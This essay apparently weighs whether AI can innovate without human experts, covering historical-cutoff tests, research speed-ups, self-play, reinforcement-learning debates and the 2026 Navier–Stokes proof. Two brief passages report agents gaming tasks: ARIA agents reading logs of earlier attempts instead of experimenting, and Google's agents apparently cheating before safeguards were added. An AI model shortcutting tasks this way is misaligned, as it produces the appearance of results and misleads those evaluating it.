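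Wolf made this prediction before the proofs of 2026, so he did not raise his standard in response to them. He also wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but they have since done so in mathematics. Many of the early AI proofs were counterexamples to conjectures, so models can at least contradict what experts expect when someone asks them to investigate.

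For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models without reasoning training kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. But no model proposed a null hypothesis (that an expected effect doesn't exist) without being asked, which people do more freely. This supports Wolf's picture of the agreeable student, although reasoning models' wider range of ideas suggests that training can change it.

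The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained on their ratings would probably learn the same preferences.

Wolf blames current incentives, arguing that models won't produce scientific revolutions until developers find a way to reward them for questioning what they know. If an AI raised an unprompted question that opened a new field, that would show developers had succeeded. As a more practical test, Wolf suggests giving a model a discovery it can't have read about and seeing whether it asks the right questions.

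### Training a model only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a historical version of this test, similar to Patel's relativity test but with a cut-off of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. As *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes it, researchers would remove relativity from the training data, supply earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and see whether the system invented principles like Einstein's. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for scientific breakthroughs in general, which would let researchers actually run Felin and Holweg's 1633 thought experiment.

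Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date, but most results so far concern what the models know rather than what they can discover. *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of books and newspapers published before Einstein's first papers on relativity. Felin and Holweg put the training data of leading models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, over 300 times as much. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models that could recall only a modest fraction of events from before their own cut-off. On one reasoning benchmark, the main model did about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. If models this weak fail to discover relativity, that is little evidence of what a strong model would do.

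A larger model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters, about four times as many as *GPT-1905*. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?*, its developers used it to study how far a model can extrapolate beyond its own period. Its 1930 cut-off is too late to test whether it could derive relativity, because physicists had already been writing about the theory for 25 years. Researchers would have to test it on a later discovery.

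Modern knowledge can also leak into models trained on old text. A scanned book may have a later preface or the wrong date, and developers often use a modern model's answers to train these models to hold a conversation. *A Language Model from 1913* avoids the second problem by taking every training answer from historical sources, and measures how much knowledge of events after the cut-off its models contain.

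Disguising a discovery is easier than training a new model, but the model may still recognize it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and had it pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's theory of the ether. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time with the names left in, but only 48 percent of the time with the names disguised, which is no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognize the formula.

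The model appears to remember history without being able to reason about it. But names also helped with the invented pairs, which had no history to remember, so disguising the names may remove useful clues as well as prevent recall. The test was also small, with 60 trials per condition, and the model was far from the strongest available.

Testing AI in artificial worlds avoids the problem of memory, because nobody has written about their laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses unfamiliar physics to find which step of a model's reasoning fails, from inferring a law to reviewing its own predictions. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, has agents look for the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. *Can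 AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that if AI learned to find simple laws in such worlds but still found none in nature, the obstacle might be physics rather than the AI, because the remaining laws may be too complex or too hard to test.

A model that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would be strong evidence against the claim that AI can only rearrange what people have written. It would not fully answer Wolf's objection, because the examiners choose the question when they choose which observations to supply. To ask that question unprompted, the model would have to decide that gravity needed a new theory when Newton's worked almost perfectly.

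## The case that AI will innovate only alongside people

Many people accept that AI can produce new results but still expect research to need experts. Research is a chain of different tasks. Even if AI does some of them very quickly, the tasks that are hard to automate limit how fast the research moves, and the people who do them remain necessary.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument that supports this view. They describe many "speed limits" between a new AI ability and its effect on the economy, because people have to build products, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators. In a September 2025 post on their newsletter of the same name, they expect slow and gradual effects even if AI keeps advancing rapidly. Their thesis is mainly about how society adopts AI, so applying it to innovation requires the further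 claim that similar obstacles stand between AI and discovery itself.

### Why people might stay

People might stay in research because they are better than AI at some part of it, because experiments take time, or because institutions require them. Only the first reason is relevant to whether AI can innovate.

If an AI instead chose the problem in the wheat fungus example and did all the specialist work, a field trial of the preservative would still take a growing season. That would delay the discovery, but the AI would still have made it. A regulator might also want a qualified person to approve the treatment before farmers could use it, but this would happen after the discovery, so the AI would still have done the research unaided.

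Institutions could also require specialists to take part in research, for example by approving every experiment. AI would then not do research unaided, even if it could. Narayanan favors something like this for AI research. Commenting in September 2026 on Anthropic's measurements of its own progress, Narayanan said that the need for people is good because it keeps them in control, and that fully autonomous self-improvement is a better target for regulation than computing power. OpenAI has likewise said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. These are reasons to keep experts involved whatever AI can do.

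### How much a partly automated process speeds up

A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows how slow tasks limit a fast process. Suppose AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

For example, if a project takes ten weeks and AI can do eight weeks' worth of the work ten times as fast, those eight weeks shrink to 0.8. The other two weeks of work still need people, so the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those two weeks, so the project could never go more than five times as fast.

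| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

Halving the share of the work that AI can't speed up doubles the upper limit on the overall speedup. The limit doubles when the share AI can speed up rises from 80 to 90 percent, and again when it rises from 99 to 99.5 percent. At 100 percent the limit disappears, and only the AI's own speed matters. Two people can therefore agree that AI will do nearly all of the work and still make very different forecasts, because small differences in the remaining share greatly change the limit.

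The formula assumes the mix of tasks is fixed. In practice, people change how they work when part of it becomes easier. According to Lambert, ideas mattered more in AI research before deep learning, and the best researchers later became those who could make their ideas run on large, complex systems. As AI takes over that engineering, ideas are becoming the scarce part again. AI can also add work. If someone had to spend an extra week reviewing the AI's output, the ten-week project would take 3.8 weeks and the speedup would fall to 2.6 times.

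The formula also doesn't allow for more of one kind of work making up for less of another. A researcher who can run a thousand cheap experiments has less need to guess which one will succeed, so fast AI can partly replace human judgment and push the gain past the limit. The share can also rise as AI gains skills, so the 80 percent row supports a permanent limit of five times the speed only if AI stops gaining them.

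### The work between the tasks

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers take AI's growing role in companies' research as evidence that full automation is on the way. Narayanan thinks this inference skips several steps. A company can hand a task to AI without fully automating it, and can automate every task without automating the process that connects them. Even an automated process might not make the field advance faster.

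Narayanan expects people to keep the "interstitial tasks", the essential but hard-to-formalize work between tasks. Once people understand something well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI. Even if AI did every task anyone had written down, its share of the work in the formula would still be below 100 percent.

Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. In 2025 many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all code. Many companies have since reached that point and still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that users are much better off. Narayanan calls a similar outcome the default expectation for AI research, but accepts that one precedent doesn't guarantee it. Patel expects AI to take over AI research soon, but also thinks it is naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6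 could already automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities.

Claims of autonomy often omit this connecting work. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so Google's team added safeguards and ran the task again. Google didn't explain what it counted as human intervention or say how many attempts the agents needed. So people at least wrote a long specification, noticed a bad result and decided to start over, as researchers also do. The critics still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no help.

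Narayanan's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI can't learn work people find hard to formalize. Language models learned to write essays from examples, without anyone writing down the rules for a good one. They could learn interstitial work the same way, given enough examples. Such examples may be scarce because researchers seldom publish their reasons for dropping an idea, but agents that work beside people every day could collect more.

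Narayanan doesn't rely on AI's current weaknesses in creativity and judgment either, because AI might overcome them soon. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small study, based on two papers, in which agents showed these weaknesses. The case therefore rests largely on obstacles outside the AI, most of which would slow discovery without making experts necessary to it.

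### When experiments set the pace

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a different reason to doubt that AI research will soon outpace people. In the November 2026 debate that Patel published, his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is about the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that recursive self-improvement could continue through many tenfold gains without more chips or real-world data, perhaps giving ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely in the next three years. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for so much data and its other limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over the research.

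The obstacle is easiest to see with computing power. Researchers usually can't tell whether a change to a model will work until they try it, which uses chips. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used before would have plenty of ideas but few chances to test them. Economists call two inputs complements if plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If thinking and computing power are complements, a shortage of chips will eventually stall self-improvement, however many AI researchers there are.

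Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether computing power can substitute for research labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model estimated that it can. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, suggested that it can't. The data cover only four companies and end before agents did much research, so they can't settle the question.

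Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than one input can replace another in most industries. More careful design, for instance, can get the same information from fewer experiments. The paper also argues that there is a good chance a shortage of chips won't slow a software intelligence explosion until a late stage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument about data. Current methods would need a huge number of examples to automate every job, but an AI superhuman at AI research could invent a method that needs far fewer. This works only if AI can become that good with the chips and data it already has, which Erdil doubts.

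None of this gives experts a lasting role. Erdil's argument is about how far AI can get on fixed resources, but companies keep adding chips. Although a shortage of chips can hold up both AI and human specialists, it doesn't make the AI need the specialists.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One disagreement is about learning from experience. Kapoor and Narayanan compared AlphaZero, which mastered its games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Mistakes on the road can have serious consequences, so developers could expand testing only a little each round. They argue that new knowledge about medicine or society would also require experiments on people, and that societies won't let AI developers expand these quickly. Narayanan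 writes in a set of slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, AI took so long to learn to drive because it needs much more data than people do, and that need could fall, even below the human level. A reader of the essay objected that learners may be adapting abilities for balance and movement that evolution had already given them. This weakens the comparison for driving, but less so for science, where Erdil thinks evolution gave people less of an advantage. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need fewer drug trials, but it would still have to wait for each one to finish.

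The two groups also disagree about which users set the pace of AI adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan found that organizations making important decisions about people, such as courts and insurers, mostly use decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users matter more than the most cautious. A hospital may take a long time to decide whether to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. AI companies adopt AI even faster, because they face little regulation and know their own models well.

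This reply is strong in the case of AI research. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the results as showing that the company's AI is improving about twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. If AI caused the whole doubling, the formula implies that AI has sped up at least half of the work.

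A doubling of research speed is still compatible with the view that people will remain necessary, since AI could achieve it with half the work left to them. Whether the speed-up keeps growing as models improve will be more informative. It should level off if AI remains unable to do part of the research, but keep growing if AI continues to take over more of the work.

Kapoor and Narayanan had expected AI's role in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that exponential growth is gradual too, and argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

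Kapoor and Narayanan thought the reply had misidentified their disagreement, so they didn't answer it point by point in the newsletter. The AI Futures Project considers AI self-improvement central, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI, so improving its design wouldn't remove them. They also say that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, so people will become more capable as their AI tools improve. But experts will remain necessary for this reason only as long as a person using AI does better research than the AI alone.

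Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the argument, telling a machine learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Narayanan doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Still, the qualification means that past speed limits can't show that experts will always be necessary.

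### Discovery as a collective effort

Some scientists think people will stay necessary because discovery is the work of communities. Harry Collins bases this argument on years spent among physicists, and others base it on publication records. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as a reason to doubt that more AI research will bring proportionally more progress. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could hold back AI research, but says it could hold back everything else too.

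Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers produce more and more while science, by most measures, advances more slowly. AI could make this worse. If everyone consults the same few models, their ideas will grow more alike, and researchers who explore fewer directions may miss the best ones. Companies might not notice for some time, because they can count papers and experiments immediately but often recognize progress only in retrospect.

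Chu and Evans's finding is a good reason not to assume that many more AI-written papers would mean many more discoveries. It gives weaker support to the claim that experts will remain necessary, because the problem appeared in papers written by people. For that argument to hold, people would have to contribute a variety of ideas that AI can't. They probably do at present, although Evans's later study found that reasoning models produce a wider range of ideas than earlier models. Researchers could test this by giving the same open problems to teams of differently trained agents, with and without human specialists, and seeing which teams' ideas the field later takes up.

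## Whether training depends on what human experts supply

A specialist can contribute to an AI's discovery years before it happens by writing something the AI later learns from. The discovery can still count as unaided. But if AI can learn only what specialists supply, its progress will slow when they have little left to teach.

### How developers make a model

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. The pretraining loss measures how far off the model's predictions are. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but hasn't yet learned to answer questions well.

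Next, developers fine-tune the model to imitate examples of good responses, such as a physicist's full solution to a problem. They can also use a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two sources of reward. One is a separate model that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. The other, for tasks that can be checked automatically, is the check itself. Training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the usual version of RLVR, somebody still has to write the problems, along with the correct answers or the tests that a program must pass, so the statement in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that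 RLVR dispenses with human feedback is true only of the grading.

Pretraining mostly uses what specialists have already published, while the later stages often need material that specialists write for the purpose. A civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour training models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which also reports that platforms like Mercor place doctors and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Some specialists write rubrics, checklists of what a good answer should contain. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with US data-labeling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though that figure covers much more than expert work.

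This spending is good evidence that expert material still improves models, but not that it is irreplaceable. Companies need it partly because much of the work in fields like law can't be checked automatically. *SARL* (2026) calls this a bottleneck and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't require correct answers. People would still have to judge what counts as good structure, though that may be easier than grading every answer.

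### Learning Go from the rules alone

The best-known system that learned without expert examples is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random play and never saw a human game.

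AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates how good each move in a board position is and who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The network then adjusts its estimates to match the moves the search selected and the player who won. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the program can keep improving by playing itself.

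AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, and after three days and 4.9 million games it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered well-known opening sequences and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had started from human data. In Go, expert examples were unnecessary and may have held the earlier programs back.

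People still supplied some knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. People also designed the network and the learning algorithm. The scoring that people use isn't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the researchers used a formal version that a program can apply to any final position.

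Several features of Go made this possible. The rules determine exactly what each move does, so the program could play millions of games in simulation. Both players can see the whole board. Every game ends with a winner, and winning is all that matters. The program always had an opponent of its own strength, so its games got harder as it improved.

Most research has few of these features. A biologist can't work out from a short list of rules what a drug will do to a cell, and experiments don't end in a clear win or loss as games do. Formal mathematics comes closer because a proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is valid, but something else has to choose the next theorem and make sure it is neither too easy nor too hard.

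### Later systems that need less human material

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for good solutions by rewriting computer programs. Language models alter some of the better programs in a collection, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best are added to the collection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. The process has the variation, evaluation and retention that Sutton considers necessary for discovery.

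AlphaEvolve doesn't need an expert's solution to the problem, but it does need a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator, which the user typically supplies. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a programmer likewise provides expert-guided instructions, starting code and a way to score the results.

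The evaluator can be hard to get right. Suppose a mathematician wants to pack as many circles as possible into a square, and the evaluator ignores very small overlaps. AlphaEvolve might find a record packing in which the circles overlap slightly. The mathematician would have to notice this and tighten the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided it to valid solutions. Much of what they knew about the problem became clear to them only when they saw the system's early attempts.

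*Absolute Zero* (2025) also does without human problems at the reinforcement learning stage. A single model sets itself coding tasks and then solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that would produce the output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

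A code executor runs each proposed program to confirm that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. It can then check the model's solutions. The model gets the highest reward for setting tasks that it can solve only occasionally, which keeps the difficulty close to its own level, much as self-play did in Go.

In *Absolute Zero*, people still chose the three kinds of task and the rules for accepting a task, and the model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining. The model learned to pose tasks that were useful for its own training, whereas a researcher has to find questions whose answers other people want. The paper therefore shows that a model can generate its own exercises, but provides little evidence about whether it could choose a research problem.

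AlphaGo Zero, AlphaEvolve and *Absolute Zero* all relied on people to design their learning or search algorithms. In December 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* a machine-discovered learning rule, which determines how an agent changes in response to experience. They had agents learn to play 57 Atari games and gradually adjusted the rule so that agents using it learned better. According to 2026 notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the resulting rule, Disco57, outperformed earlier rules designed by people on the Atari games. It also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it. A version discovered using a more varied set of environments did better still.

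Disco57 is relevant to Erdil's argument that developers mainly lacked a good enough learning algorithm, because it shows that machines can help search for one. But people designed the search method and chose the games, which came with scores. Experts no longer had to supply the answers in AlphaEvolve, the exercises in *Absolute Zero* or the learning rule in Disco57, but people still supplied the test of success in all three.

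### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Even with a good test, reinforcement learning might only make a model better at using what it learned from human text. Training can reward only answers the model produces, so some researchers suspect that it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

To investigate, they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then:

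pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has about an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries. A high pass@k at large *k* shows that the model can reach a solution, even if it rarely does.

An invented example shows why this matters. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem on 20 percent of tries and another on 2 percent. Afterward, it solves the easier problem on 90 percent of tries but never solves the harder one. Its average results would be:

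| Tries per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

On a single try, the trained model looks far better. With enough tries, the original model solves more.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised first-try success from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered success within 256 tries. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

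A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which could have inflated the base model's results. So Yue and colleagues read its answers to 25 hard questions that it had rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation did expand what a model could solve, because the student model learned patterns from a stronger teacher model.

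Two replies in 2025 disputed this. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on recent competition problems even with many tries. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' hand checks. Those checks covered few problems, but Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it could have made mistakes.

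Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks. It learned to solve some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base model.

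Training can lose solutions that the base model finds only rarely. A typical method has the model try each problem several times and compares the results. With eight tries, a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only about an 8 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer. If every try fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison, and training on other problems may make the rare solution even less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that losses were concentrated on problems like these. Its remedy is to train fully only on problems where the base model succeeds often enough, and to keep the model close to its original behavior on the rest. In a study of 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary training lost. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw is therefore at least partly due to the training method, but preserving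 these solutions doesn't show that training can add new abilities.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can add abilities if the problems come in a suitable order. A model gets no signal from a problem it never solves, but succeeding on easier problems first can enable it to solve the harder one. People often choose the order, though *Absolute Zero* suggests that a model could learn to do some of the ordering itself.

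Figures from AI companies suggest that training after pretraining greatly improves what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. The tests used different settings, so small gaps may mean little. Even the larger gaps don't settle the dispute, because a model that became more reliable would score higher too.

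The dispute also depends on how many tries the base model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of tries, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so they use realistic numbers, up to about a thousand. Saying the base model "can already do it" therefore means only that it can do it within about a thousand tries, and a longer problem may need far more.

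Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 percent, it will succeed about 13 percent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but it can now find a proof it would almost never have found before. That proof could be new to mathematics. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, a model could still make original contributions by combining familiar steps. It would have more trouble with a discovery that needed a step its base model would practically never take.

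### Whether AI output can replace human text

If models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, errors might build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. Quality fell, and unusual content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

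Rare content is easily lost because each generation of models trains on only a sample of the previous generation's output. If an idea appears in one text in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand texts will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the idea has no way to recover it. This would be a particular problem for research, where neglected ideas sometimes turn out to be useful.

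However, the experiment replaced most or all of the human text in every generation, which developers don't need to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original data, the degradation was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added the new output to it, which prevented collapse in their experiments with text, images and molecules.

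They also explained why, using a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest output makes up a shrinking share of them, so the second round adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its original level.

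Both studies mostly trained models on AI output without checking its quality. RLVR also trains a model on its own output, but rewards only the answers that pass a test, so errors are less likely to build up where the test is reliable. Developers may therefore need to keep the human text they already have, but avoiding collapse doesn't require experts to keep writing more.

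## How much people contributed to the mathematical results of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence so far that AI can make original contributions. They are new, computers have checked the most famous proofs line by line, and mathematicians had wanted some of the answers for decades. People's share of the work varied widely. OpenAI's staff directed thousands of agents in one project, a mathematician guided Claude for weeks in another, and hundreds of less famous results came mostly from single prompts.

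### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Such a "blowup" can't happen in a real fluid, so if the equations allow one, they would stop describing real fluids at that point.

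OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, published in September 2026, proves that a blowup is possible. For any positive viscosity, it constructs a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed while its energy stays bounded. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The force must be smooth because an infinitely strong push would make the problem trivial. The breakdown therefore has to come from the fluid's own motion, and the terms of the equations must become enormous yet cancel so exactly that only a smooth force remains.

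OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its staff heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, so that some looked for a proof of smoothness and others for a blowup. They also included easier problems, such as the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours.

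That success convinced staff that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, received this kind of guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

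The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion for all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That seems right, since no person needed to correct the proof step by step, but people decided which partial result mattered and where to send the computing power. Those decisions were few, and some look easy to automate. For example, a coordinating agent could move agents to the problem that most resembles one they have just solved.

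### The dispute over the method

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for about a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. It was a personal collaboration. Forkast reports that they used Claude and OpenAI's models. On September 7, the day before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs that several fluid equations, including Euler's, can blow up under a smooth force. They credited the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing blowups with rougher forces.

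Buckmaster became suspicious after hearing that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth force. Almost nobody else was attacking the problem that way, and Buckmaster doubted that a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI staff first said on a call that the model had simply received the problem, but it then emerged that a whole team had worked on it and had tried easier problems first. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project and asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, but did not claim to know that it had.

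OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough on the Euler equations on August 15, within those two months, so if OpenAI's later statement is right, the model could have learned only from their earlier, less advanced drafts. Buckmaster also complained of pressure from OpenAI's staff in private conversations, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

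The smooth force is weak evidence of copying, because the official problem lists a forced blowup among the acceptable answers and OpenAI assigned every version to some group of agents. The way the proof builds the blowup is better evidence of where its ideas came from. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the AI used, so human specialists supplied part of the method. The approach could have reached the agents without a leak, because the two mathematicians' papers were public and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

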